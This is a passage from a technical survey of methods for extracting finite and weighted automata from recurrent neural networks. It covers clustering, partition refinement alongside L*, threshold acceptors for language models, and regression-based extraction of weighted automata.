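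Their networks had 20 hidden units and learned nine regular languages, including the seven Tomita languages, as well as addition in bases 2 and 4. For the third Tomita language, only four units stayed active. The vectors fell into eight compact clusters, which minimisation reduced to the correct five states. Vectors that the researchers pushed out of the clusters moved to the centres of the expected clusters within a few symbols. The training strings had at most 100 symbols, yet the networks remained 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols. A standard LSTM began to fail on the same language after about 300,000 symbols.

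These results show that stable clusters are possible, but the noise was added to create them. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth had earlier taken a similar approach, replacing the continuous update with a step function, and Kolen had remarked that such a network clusters its states in the same way as a digital circuit.

Van Rossem and Saxe offer an explanation of how clusters can form without such measures. Take two prefixes whose vectors are close and whose correct answers agree on every continuation in the training data. If the network already answers correctly from one vector, moving the other towards it tends to improve the answers there too, because the output varies continuously with the vector. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two together until they merge. In their simplified model, a pair with matching answers merges if

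C < N · G^(n−m).

N is the number of continuations that the training data contain for the pair, m is the length of the shorter prefix, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. C is a constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each symbol. It is below 1, and smaller initial weights make it smaller. More data and longer prefixes both make merging more likely, which explains why vectors for short strings often stay separate.

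In their experiment on the parity of 1s, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and the two vectors in every pair led to the same future outputs. Experiments on randomly generated automata gave similar results. But merging depended on the training conditions. With too little data or large initial weights, the network fitted its training strings perfectly but kept a separate state for each, and its accuracy on strings of length 100 was no better than chance.

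### Clusters compared with known automata

Muškardin and colleagues tested the assumption on a much wider range of networks. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages, 54 of which came from randomly generated automata, and 15 context-free languages. They kept the networks that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly, which left 1,350 for the regular languages and 600 for the context-free ones. They then ran each network alongside the correct automaton on 2,000 strings, which gave about 10,000 hidden vectors, each labelled with the automaton's current state.

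After clustering the vectors, they scored each cluster k by its ambiguity:

amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) · log_|Q| (n_qk / n_k)

Q is the set of the automaton's states, n_k is the number of vectors in the cluster, and n_qk is the number of those labeled q. States with no vectors in the cluster contribute 0. The score is an entropy, scaled to run from 0, when all the vectors have the same label, to 1, when they are spread evenly over all the states. In the three-unit example, each k-means cluster contained equal numbers of vectors from two of the four states, so each would score 0.5. The weighted ambiguity of a clustering is the average of its clusters' scores, weighted by cluster size. A clustering is perfect if this average is 0.

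A context-free language needs an automaton with a stack, a memory of unlimited height in which only the top symbol is accessible. The automaton's full state includes everything on the stack, so the researchers tried three simpler labels: the automaton's location (its state without the stack), the location plus the stack's height, and the location plus the top symbol. The table gives the number of networks with a perfect clustering. The number of states in the smallest correct automaton is n, and the researchers increased n for the two labels that include stack information.

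| Method | Average clusters (regular) | Regular, of 1,350 | Location only, of 600 | With stack height, of 600 | With top symbol, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 49 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 783 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean shift, radius α/4 | 136 | 1,296 | 78 | 31 | 32 |
| Mean shift, radius α/8 | 391 | 1,331 | 260 | 81 | 66 |
| Logistic regression | – | 1,235 | 43 | 30 | 35 |

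With one cluster for each of the n true states, k-means almost never succeeded on the regular languages. It was perfect for 209 networks with 2n clusters, 432 with 4n and 783 (58%) with 8n, so most networks evidently spread a single true state over several separate areas. Even with 8n clusters, the worst weighted ambiguity was 0.67. K-means with 8n clusters was perfect for at least three quarters of the GRUs, whereas simple networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit, had the highest ambiguity on average.

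Unlike clustering, logistic regression needs the correct state labels, which aren't available when extracting an unknown automaton. The researchers gave it these labels to test whether flat boundaries could separate the states, and found that they could in 1,235 networks. In at least 452 of those, k-means with 8n clusters still mixed some states.

Mean shift repeatedly moves each point to the average of the points within a chosen radius, then groups points that end in the same place. The radius determines the number of clusters, and α is the radius that the software estimated from the data. At α/8 the method was perfect for nearly 99% of the regular-language networks, but it used up to 1,448 clusters. To save time, the researchers ran it on only a quarter of the vectors, about 2,500, so 1,448 clusters held fewer than two vectors each on average. A cluster with one vector always scores 0.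 The result at α/4 is more informative, although its 136 clusters are still about 16 for each true state.

On the context-free languages, k-means with 8n clusters was perfect for only 10 to 16 of the 600 networks, depending on the label. Some failure was inevitable because nesting is unlimited, but the clusters usually failed to match even the automaton's few locations. The average weighted ambiguity was about 0.24, compared with 0.018 for the regular languages.

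On the regular languages, more accurate networks had less ambiguous clusters, with a correlation of −0.80. On the context-free languages there was almost no correlation (−0.01), and even accurate networks often scored badly for ambiguity. The correlation on the regular languages may be partly due to the score, which compares clusters with the states of the target language rather than those of the network. A network that has learned a slightly different language can therefore score badly even if its clusters are unambiguous for its own behaviour.

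These findings are hard to apply to an unfamiliar network because n is unknown before extraction, so nobody can set k to 8n in advance. The ambiguity score also requires the correct automaton, so an experimenter cannot use it to tell whether k-means has worked. The practical alternative is to raise k until the minimised automaton stops changing, and then compare it with the network on new strings.

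### Merging similar vectors

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing the number of states. They sample strings and build a tree with one state for each prefix, labelling each state with the network's answer for that prefix. They then merge two states if they have the same label and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 1 − κ). Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

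The threshold κ replaces k, and it can also be badly chosen. For the second Tomita language, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. In most experiments, Merrill and Tsilivis used κ = 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine threshold of 0.99, on networks with 100 tanh units. If all the units are saturated at ±1, two vectors that differ in one unit have a cosine of 0.98, so this threshold merges only identical vectors. They prove that this still works if the vectors are slightly off their saturated values, but the proof does not cover networks that are far from saturation.

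With 300 sampled strings, the method recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in all five trials. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five trials, and the automata averaged 99.6% accuracy. K-means with k = 20 also recovered the first six, but on the seventh it produced a one-state automaton with 57% accuracy.

They also found that continuing to train a network after it reached perfect accuracy made extraction easier. Their networks reached 100% on validation strings within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). For the sixth Tomita language, extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after two, although accuracy was 100% both times. On the first six languages, the number of states left after merging, but before minimisation, tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp temporary rises. This suggests that further training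 compresses the state space by bringing duplicate states together, much as van Rossem and Saxe later described, so clusters may still be forming after a network reaches perfect accuracy. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push the units towards saturation, but they call this explanation speculative.

More recent methods adjust the threshold or test the result by experiment. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that links hidden vectors within a distance ε, treats each connected group as a state, and tries to merge the groups into a deterministic machine. If this leads to a contradiction, the procedure halves ε and starts again. A small enough ε always gives a consistent machine, so consistency is weak evidence. The extracted machine also stopped changing once the sample of runs was large enough, which is stronger evidence. In *Passive Learning of Lattice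 Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), every sampled run remains possible in the automaton after merging. Merging can also add runs that the network would never produce, so the paper uses experiments to assess how faithful the automaton is to the network.

Ginn and colleagues applied clustering to real language data. They added a training penalty that limits how much each update can stretch the distance between two vectors, which counters the kind of growth Kolen described, and found that it made extraction more reliable. In a comparison on four datasets, training on the correct output at every symbol showed no clear advantage over training the network only to accept or reject, although they had expected to need it to get well-separated states. For inflecting words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, their extracted transducer and an expert's both got 86.5% of the test words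 right, but theirs had 280 states and the expert's had 30.

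## Can the partition be corrected while extraction runs?

A region that mixes two true states looks like any other, so an experimenter who has chosen a bad k or a bad threshold may not notice. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues published a method that exposes such regions during extraction, and they tested it on more networks in the extended version of 2022. The method runs L* and a partition side by side to produce two candidate automata for the same network. If the automata label a string differently, at least one of them is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which. The string is then either a counterexample for L* or a reason to split a region.

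### Exploring two automata together

One automaton is the current hypothesis of L*, and the other is extracted from the partition. Weiss and colleagues extract the second with the search that Omlin and Giles introduced, which stops following a path when it reaches a region it has already explored. During the search, they step through the hypothesis with the same symbols, pairing each region with the hypothesis state that the same string reaches.

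The pairing works as a test because L* proposes only minimal automata, in which, for any two states, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. Several regions may pair with the same hypothesis state, since a partition can split one true state across many regions. But if one region pairs with two hypothesis states, the two automata accept different languages. The search therefore checks for two kinds of conflict.

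- In a classification conflict, the network's label for a string differs from the hypothesis's label for it. That string is a counterexample, and the search returns it to L*.
- In a partitioning conflict, a string reaches a region that is already paired with a different hypothesis state.

A partitioning conflict takes more work to resolve, because either automaton could be wrong. Suppose the string w₁ reached the region earlier and w₂ has just reached it. The hypothesis puts them in different states, so a short search through it finds a continuation s for which it gives w₁s and w₂s different labels. The partition's automaton gives w₁s and w₂s the same label, because it puts w₁ and w₂ in the same state. The program runs the network on both extended strings. If the network's label for either one differs from the hypothesis's, the program gives that string to L* as a counterexample. If both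 labels match the hypothesis's, the network itself distinguishes w₁ from w₂, and the program splits the region.

This is the Myhill–Nerode test again. The partition gives two prefixes that might be equivalent, the hypothesis gives a continuation that might separate them, and the network's labels show whether it does. Earlier partition-based methods had no source of continuations to try.

Often several strings have reached the region before w₂. The program tries s after each of them, looking for a counterexample, before it considers a split. After a split, the program restarts the exploration, though it can often reuse what it has already explored. It keeps the partition from one equivalence query to the next. When it has several counterexamples, it returns the shortest, because Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it more accurate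 on other strings.

### The three-unit network again

The small network on which k-means failed shows how this works. Its first two units record whether the numbers of 0s and 1s are even. Its third unit is 10 after a 1 and −10 otherwise, and never affects the output. The partition begins as a single region, and each split here uses the plane midway between the two conflicting vectors. L* begins with the same two-state hypothesis as in the worked example of L*.

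| Strings in the same region | Hypothesis | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and 0 | accept, reject | accept, reject | split by the first unit |
| ε and 1 | accept, reject | accept, reject | split, in effect, by the third unit |
| 0 and 10 | reject, accept | reject, reject | counterexample 10 |

The separating continuation is the empty string each time, because one hypothesis state accepts and the other rejects.

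The split between ε and 1 is poor. Their vectors, (1, 1, −10) and (1, −1, 10), differ by 2 in the second unit and by 20 in the third, so the plane between them separates strings by their last symbol, much as k-means did. The partition now has three regions, each of which mixes two true states. It still produces the counterexample 10, which leads L* directly to the correct four-state automaton.

In the next equivalence query, the search finds five more partitioning conflicts. The hypothesis is now correct, so each conflict leads to a split, and the search ends with eight regions that hold one vector each. K-means also needed eight clusters here, but with k-means someone has to choose that number in advance.

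Dividing the third unit by 100 changes the partition but not the automaton. The split between ε and 1 then follows the second unit, and the search ends with four regions instead of eight. L* still receives the counterexample 10 and returns the same four states.

This method depends much less on the network's internals than clustering does. The hidden vectors' coordinates affect which counterexamples the search finds and when it stops, but they cannot add a false state to the result, because L* creates states only from the network's labels. Weiss and colleagues write that concrete input to the network justifies every state of the final automaton.

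### How the program splits a region

Weiss and colleagues split regions with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. They use a version whose boundary can curve, so it can enclose an area around the new vector and exclude the vectors that reached the region earlier. With only one vector on each side, this boundary is the midway plane from the example.

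A decision tree stores the splits. Each internal node holds one classifier, and each leaf is a region. To find a vector's region, the program starts at the root and applies one classifier after another until it reaches a leaf. Each split adds exactly one region, however many hidden units the network has. If the tree is lopsided, finding a region may take almost as many classifier evaluations as there are regions.

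The SVM always separates the new vector from at least one of the earlier ones, but sometimes not from all of them. If grouping it with those that remain causes a conflict later, that conflict can trigger another split.

### Why the search needs help at the start

If the partition is very coarse and the hypothesis is very small, the two automata can agree while both are wrong. This can happen with a network that has learned the fourth Tomita language, the binary strings without three 0s in a row. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so the first hypothesis from L* is a single accepting state. The partition is still a single region. The search tries those three strings, finds matching labels, and always returns to the same region and the same state. It then has nothing left to explore, so the hypothesis passes the check even though it accepts every string, including 000.

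Weiss and colleagues guard against this in two ways. The first is to check some extra strings directly against the hypothesis. For the Tomita and random languages, they tried 100 random strings of up to ten symbols whenever the search was about to accept the hypothesis. On the third, fourth and seventh Tomita languages, the first counterexample came from these random strings, not from the partition. These are the only Tomita languages that contain the empty string, 0 and 1, so the search begins with one region and one state, as in the example above, and can find no conflict.

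The other safeguard is an aggressive first split. At the first partitioning conflict, the program compares the new vector with the average of the earlier ones and picks the ten hidden units in which they differ most. It then cuts the whole space along each of these units, at the midpoint between the two values, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. This resembles Omlin and Giles's grid, but it uses only ten units and puts the cuts where the conflicting vectors differ.

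To see how much these measures matter, Weiss and colleagues reduced the first split to one hidden unit, removed the random strings, and repeated their main experiment. Most extractions then stopped at the first hypothesis because they found no counterexample. They typically took a fraction of a second and returned automata with about two states. Average agreement with the networks, which had been 88% or more in every setting, fell to between 54% and 75%. The experiment removed both safeguards together, so it doesn't show which one matters more.

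The safeguards do not always work. In the 2018 experiments, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on 54 random languages. The search accepted an automaton for exactly the target language in 36 cases, but in one case it accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. If the other two automata in its group of three matched their networks perfectly, the reported averages imply that this one agreed with its network on only about 80% of random strings. Weiss and colleagues suggest cutting along more than ten units if the result is too simple, but someone has to check for this by sampling.

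### Refinement, grids and k-means on the same networks

The extended version compares three methods on 180 networks. Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random languages and trained six two-layer networks on each, a GRU and an LSTM at each of three hidden sizes. They limited their own method to 30 seconds per network and the grid method, which cut each hidden unit only once, to 500 seconds. They ran k-means with no time limit and used the best of seven values of k, from 1 to 31.

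The table shows results on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Each cell gives the LSTM figure and then the GRU figure, each averaged over ten networks. Many grid extractions ran out of time and left automata with missing transitions, so the last column gives coverage, the share of strings that the automaton could read to the end.

| Symbols, states in target | Hidden size | Refinement: agreement | K-means: agreement | Grid: coverage |
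|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3, 5 | 100 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3, 5 | 500 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 | 0.21, 0.00 |
| 5, 5 | 50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.79, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 5, 5 | 100 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.41 |
| 5, 5 | 500 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| 3, 10 | 50 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.67, 0.83 | 0.31, 0.14 |
| 3, 10 | 100 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.74, 0.94 | 0.02, 0.06 |
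| 3, 10 | 500 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The grid automata had between about 17,000 and 103,000 states on average, and they nearly always agreed with the network on the strings they covered. This could mean that even one cut per unit is fine enough to capture the network's behaviour. Weiss and colleagues point out another possible explanation: there were so many regions that each vector the search visited may have had its own. In that case, the automaton would only be a record of the strings explored.

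K-means matched refinement on GRUs trained on five-state languages, but did much worse on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues don't explain the difference. Scale may be part of the reason, since an LSTM's memory cells have no upper limit, while a GRU's hidden values stay between −1 and 1. In the three-unit network, one large, irrelevant unit was enough to distort the k-means clusters. The SVM splits also depend on distances, but further conflicts can reveal a bad split and lead to its repair.

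The comparison is somewhat unfair to k-means because 31 clusters may have been too few. Muškardin and colleagues later found that even eight clusters per true state, which would be 40 or 80 here, separated the states perfectly in only 58% of their networks. For the GRUs with hidden size 100 and ten-state targets, the selected k was 31, the highest value available, in all ten extractions, which suggests that a larger k would have done better. A larger k would also have taken longer, and k-means was already slower in most settings, with average times of 22 to 290 seconds, compared with 3 to 31 seconds for refinement. More clusters also do not always help. On a network trained to recognize email addresses, values of k up to 100 produced only an automaton that rejected everything.

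Refinement did worst, at 0.88 and 0.92, on the small, imperfectly trained networks, where extraction usually hit its time limit.

### When L* becomes the bottleneck

Weiss and colleagues then tried languages with ten states and ten symbols, using networks too small to learn them with the same training procedure. The 40 networks averaged between 74% and 79% accuracy on their test sets. None of the extractions finished, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

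Extra time made the hypotheses only slightly more accurate. When the limit rose from 50 to 1,000 seconds, their average size grew from 113–141 states to 728–830, depending on the type and size of network. Their agreement with the networks on long strings rose by three to five percentage points, to 81–90%. The average number of counterexamples per extraction rose from five or six to between seven and ten.

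The observation table made extraction slow. Equivalence queries, which look for counterexamples, took less than 1.5 seconds on average. A hypothesis with 800 states over ten symbols needs a table of at least 8,001 rows, and each new column requires a label for every row. Each of the 1,000-second runs spent at least 314 seconds on a single update of the hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant, such as the TTT algorithm from 2014.

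A faster learner would still have trouble with networks that behave in complicated ways. L* does not account for noise, so it treats each stray error by the network as part of the language and adds the states needed to reproduce it.

Gradual splitting contributed little in these runs. The final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 regions on average, and the aggressive first split created 1,024 of them. That leaves only five to eleven later splits, even after 1,000 seconds. The partition's own automaton agreed with the networks on only 61% to 70% of strings and did not improve with time.

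One reason is that the program always uses a counterexample, if it has one, before splitting a region, so it improves the hypothesis first. Another, which Weiss and colleagues suggest, is that L* checks each state against many continuations, while the partition's automaton uses only a region's label and its next transitions. For both reasons, the program returns the hypothesis and discards the partition when time runs out. The partition is used to find counterexamples, and it can do that without being a good model of the network.

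### What agreement between the automata leaves open

When the search ends without a conflict, the hypothesis and the partition's automaton are equivalent, but both may differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee to future work. If all the vectors in each region had the same future, agreement would prove that the hypothesis matches the network. But the search continues from only one vector in each region, so if two vectors in a region have different futures and the hypothesis also merges the strings that lead to them, no conflict arises.

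The result of extraction can depend heavily on when the search stops. In an experiment from the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize strings of letters and digits in which the digits 1 to 5 all appear in order, with repeats allowed. The network made no errors on 20,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds of extraction, L* proposed the correct automaton for the target language. The search split regions for another 85 seconds before it found that the network accepts *aca11*, which contains none of the digits 2 to 5. After 400 seconds, the hypothesis had 118 states and extraction still hadn't finished. With a one-minute limit, the program would have returned the target automaton, and it would have looked as if the network had learned the language perfectly.

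In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) also found counterexamples to wrong automata that other extraction methods had produced. They used the structure of a learned automaton to choose test strings, without reading any hidden states.

The method also needs the network's hidden vectors, so it cannot run on a network that returns only labels. As with clustering, those vectors must contain the network's complete state.

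### A cheaper way to split

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the SVM with the midway plane. They presented the work at a conference in October 2025. For two conflicting vectors h₁ and h₂ with midpoint m, a vector x goes to one side or the other according to the sign of

(h₂ − h₁) · (x − m).

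This takes a subtraction and a dot product, with no classifier to train. When a single vector has a different label from its region, they draw the plane between that vector and the average of the others.

They trained one LSTM and one GRU, each with 16 hidden units, on each of 27 regular languages, including the seven Tomita languages. They limited extraction to ten seconds. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on 100% of test strings, to the nearest percent, for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The worst result, 68%, was for an LSTM trained on strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. That language needs 32 states, one for each possible sequence of the last five symbols, and the search was still finding conflicts when time ran out.

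Neither network had learned the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Both were 83% accurate, and half the strings they accepted did not belong to the language. The extracted automata had four states, the number the target language requires, and reproduced the networks' behaviour on all the test strings, including their mistakes.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also ran the same procedure with SVMs in place of planes. It was significantly slower with SVMs, though only just for GRUs (p = 0.046, against p = 0.004 for LSTMs). Total time is an imperfect measure because many runs lasted until the time limit, but the last split or counterexample also came significantly later with SVMs. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single region meant fewer splits were needed, but the time spent on clustering cancelled out the gain.

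These results are weak evidence of how much the partition helps. Weiss and colleagues explore further only from new regions and add separating continuations to the strings they reach, so they can find long counterexamples without trying every shorter string. Wickramasinghe and colleagues try all strings in order, up to the maximum training length of 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for larger ones, and measure agreement on the same range of strings. Since their program runs the network on every string it tries, it could find every counterexample it can return without a partition, by comparing the network's label with the hypothesis's. The paper does not report a comparison with this approach.

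## Are partition-based methods limited to yes-or-no networks?

Almost all the networks discussed so far either accept or reject their input, and almost all the automata extracted from them are DFAs. Many networks produce other kinds of output. A game-playing network picks one of several actions, a language model gives a probability to every possible next symbol, and a sentiment analysis network may return a score for how positive a text is. Whether partitioning the hidden states can help with these networks depends on how the published algorithms use the labels "accept" and "reject".

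### Where the two labels enter

Weiss and colleagues define the output function as mapping every automaton state, and every hidden vector, to accept or reject. Their algorithm uses these labels to mark regions, detect classification conflicts, find the continuation that resolves a partitioning conflict, and fill the table of L*. These four steps require only checking whether two labels are equal, so none depends on there being exactly two. The partition maps hidden vectors to region numbers without using labels, and the network's update function determines the transitions between regions.

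Some early partition methods were not limited to yes-or-no networks. In *Learning and Extracting Initial Mealy Automata with a Modular Neural Network Model*, Tiňo and Šajda (1995) trained a network to translate input strings into output strings. They divided its state space with a self-organizing map, a relative of k-means, and extracted Mealy machines, which produce an output symbol on every transition. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted Moore machines from a network trained to predict language.

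### Any finite number of labels

Adriaensen and Maene use a version of L* in which the table entries come from any finite set of labels. The tests for whether the table is closed and consistent stay the same, because they only compare rows. Each state takes its label from the column for the empty continuation, so the result is a Moore machine. As before, a closed and consistent table gives a machine that reproduces every entry, and a counterexample is any string that the network and the machine label differently.

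Suppose a network reads 0s and 1s and reports both parities. It outputs A if both counts are even, B if only the number of 0s is odd, C if only the number of 1s is odd, and D if both are odd. L* then needs only one column:

| Group | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | A |
| S | 0 | B |
| S | 1 | C |
| S | 01 | D |
| extension | 00 | A |
| extension | 10 | D |
| extension | 11 | A |
| extension | 010 | C |
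| extension | 011 | B |

The first hypothesis is already the correct four-state machine, after nine labels and one equivalence query. The acceptor in the earlier example needed 27 labels and three equivalence queries for the same four states. Having more than two possible labels helps because it immediately separates some states that a yes-or-no answer separates only after further symbols.

A large set of possible labels is not a problem in itself, because each state has only one label. In character prediction, a common training task, the network marks which symbols could come next in a valid string and whether the string could end here. With 26 letters, this allows 2²⁷ labels, or about 134 million, but a machine with ten states uses at most ten of them.

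The partition needs just as little adjustment. Each region takes the label the network gives its first vector, and any mismatch of labels is a conflict. The earlier argument that clean regions give an exact automaton does not depend on the number of labels, so it also covers Moore machines. Adriaensen and Maene combined their version of L* with the refinement method of Weiss and colleagues and applied it to transformers. As one safeguard against stopping too early, Weiss and colleagues can start with one accepted and one rejected string; Adriaensen and Maene instead supply all strings of three symbols.

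Extra output labels can make a bad partition easier to notice, but they don't repair it. In the three-unit network, all four k-means clusters mixed true states, but only two contained conflicting yes-or-no labels. If the network output the true state (A, B, C or D) instead, all four clusters would contain conflicting labels.

### Machines whose labels are actions

A recurrent policy is a network that chooses an action after each observation, such as a frame of a video game. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, noted that existing extraction methods did not directly apply to policies, which require Moore machines. Their method divides the hidden-state space with a second network, a quantized bottleneck, which compresses a hidden vector into a short code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 and then reconstructs the vector from the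 code. Vectors with the same code belong to the same region.

This is similar to the grid of Omlin and Giles, except that the coordinates are learned before they are divided into intervals. Eight three-valued code units allow 3⁸ = 6,561 regions, however many hidden units the policy has. A second bottleneck encodes the observations, so continuous inputs such as images also become symbols from a finite alphabet.

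Koul and colleagues insert both bottlenecks into the policy. If this harms performance, they train the modified policy to match the original's action probabilities. They then run it, record which code follows which, and minimise the resulting table. On artificial tasks with four actions, the modified policies performed perfectly in every configuration but one, which reached 98%. For the Atari game Pong, the researchers obtained a perfect policy with three memory states and ten observations. In some other games, the machines showed that the policy made no meaningful use of its memory, or no meaningful use of its observations.

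The resulting machine describes the policy with the bottlenecks in place, so its fidelity to the original policy must be checked separately. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that the conversion works for policies trained by any method.

### Turning a language model into an acceptor

A language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol, including a marker that ends the string. L* could treat each distribution as a label and work as before if only finitely many occurred. But Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that there is no bound on the number of states a recurrent network can reach or the number of distributions it can produce. After two prefixes that ought to share a state, the network may give the same next symbol probabilities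 of 0.3012 and 0.3013. The prefixes' rows in the table then differ, so L* makes a separate state for each. If this keeps happening, the table never closes.

One way out is to compare rows with a tolerance, which is the basis of their black-box algorithm for PDFAs. The other, which Weiss and colleagues use with the partition, is to reduce the distributions to two labels. They choose a threshold t, write $ for the end marker, and let the network accept a string w₁…wₙ if

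P($ | w₁…wₙ) ≥ t, and P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁…wᵢ) ≥ t for every i from 0 to n − 1.

This acceptor labels a hidden vector by its probability for the end marker. Whenever a symbol's probability falls below the threshold, the network moves to an artificial vector outside its normal range and stays there, so it rejects the string whatever follows. The extraction algorithm needs no other change. Since language models train only on valid strings, this method can also learn a DFA without examples of invalid ones.

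A threshold t on the probability of the whole string would not work. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 1/t strings could reach t, and the language would always be finite. For the same reason, the threshold on single symbols lets at most 1/t symbols pass after any prefix. With t = 0.1 and 28 equally likely letters, none would pass.

The threshold keeps only whether each probability is above or below t. Suppose one model follows a certain prefix with *b* 90% of the time and *c* 10%, and another does the reverse. At t = 0.1, both accept the same strings and give the same DFA. The result also depends on t, which Weiss and colleagues say needs tuning. A high value removes valid but rare symbols, while a low one admits symbols to which the model assigns low probability.

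They tried the method on two languages that no DFA can represent completely. The first was aⁿbⁿ, some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. They trained an LSTM on 5,000 examples and extracted automata from it with t = 0.1 and a 400-second limit. The hypotheses grew until they were correct for n up to 20, a range for which the smallest DFA has 42 states. Finding each counterexample took under five seconds, but L* needed about a minute to build each of the last hypotheses.

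Dyck-3, the other language, consists of correctly nested strings with three kinds of bracket, here with the letters *a*, *b* and *c* allowed anywhere. With t = 0.01, L* learned new nestings from the search almost one at a time. After 128 seconds, the 24th hypothesis handled many but not all nestings up to depth three. For example, it accepted *{([])}()* but rejected *({()})*. It also rejected the empty string, presumably because every training string had at least one symbol.

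The next hypothesis had 47 states, up from 26, because L* had begun to find irregularities in the network. For example, the GRU accepts *[([a]])*, which closes its brackets in the wrong order. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But at this threshold the network accepts any wrong bracket to which it gives a probability of at least 1%, so some of these errors may come from the choice of t.

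The partition was useful here because it supplied short counterexamples. When Weiss and colleagues instead sampled strings from the GRU's own distribution, the first counterexample was 57 symbols long, and L* did not produce another hypothesis within the time limit. Limiting each sample to ten symbols gave 23 hypotheses, but the last one accepted *]]]}*, which the network rejects.

### Regression in place of regions

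For networks that output a number, the natural kind of automaton to extract is a weighted finite automaton (WFA). After reading a string, a WFA holds a vector of weights, one per state, called its configuration. It multiplies this vector by the end vector to get the output.

A WFA with two states can give infinitely many different outputs. Suppose its configuration starts at (1, 0), stays the same after a 0, and has its first entry added to its second after a 1. After k 1s, the configuration is (1, k), and an end vector that picks out the second entry gives the output k. A Moore machine would need a separate state for every k. An automaton built from a finite partition can't produce all these outputs, because each region has only one output.

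In the weighted version of L*, which Borja Balle and Mehryar Mohri described in 2015, a table is therefore closed if every extension's row is a linear combination of the rows in S. This is a weaker condition than requiring each extension's row to equal a row in S. In the counting example, with columns for ε and 1, the rows for ε, 1 and 11 are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The third is twice the second minus the first, so two states are enough even though all three rows are different.

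In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), Okudono, Waga and colleagues build the WFA with this algorithm and use the network's hidden states to look for counterexamples. They fit a function p that predicts the WFA's configuration from the network's hidden vector, instead of assigning each hidden vector to a region. The fit uses Gaussian process regression on the strings the search has visited.

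1. Take the string h with the highest priority from a queue that at first holds only ε. If the network's output and the WFA's differ by at least e, return h as a counterexample.
2. If p is wrong about an earlier string that it places near h, fit p again.
3. Count the earlier strings that p places near h. If there are at most M, add every one-symbol extension of h to the queue, with a higher priority the further h lies from all earlier strings.
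4. Accept the WFA if the queue is empty.

Two configurations x and y count as near if

Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/n,

where β is the end vector and n the number of states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, near configurations always give outputs less than e apart. States that contribute nothing to the output have βᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum.

Okudono and colleagues observe that mapping hidden vectors to WFA configurations extends the method of Weiss and colleagues. In a DFA the configuration is a single state, so a function from hidden vectors to configurations is a partition of the hidden vectors. The search may never end if the predicted configurations are widely scattered, so the program also accepts the WFA once the string it takes from the queue is longer than any that could occur in training.

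The test networks were LSTMs trained to imitate random WFAs with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1. The baseline was a search that tries strings in order of length and ignores the hidden states. On networks trained on uniformly random strings, the regression method with M = 5 had a mean squared error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, or a typical error of about 0.02. The longest baseline search had an error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ in about the same time, so reading the hidden states brought no benefit.

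Other networks were trained only on strings in which all copies of a symbol stood together, such as *aabccc*. On these networks, the regression method with M = 2 had the lowest average error, although the longest baseline search did better in at least three of the eight settings. Okudono and colleagues suggest that the network behaves arbitrarily on strings unlike its training data, and that a small M keeps the search away from them. This helps in modelling the network's normal use, but the WFA may miss what the network does on other strings.

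They also trained a network to output 1 − (1/2)ᴺ for balanced parentheses of depth N and 0 for unbalanced ones, a function that no WFA can compute. If negligible weights are ignored, the extracted WFAs recognized balanced parentheses up to depth one with M = 5 and up to depth two with M = 15.

### Counting every transition

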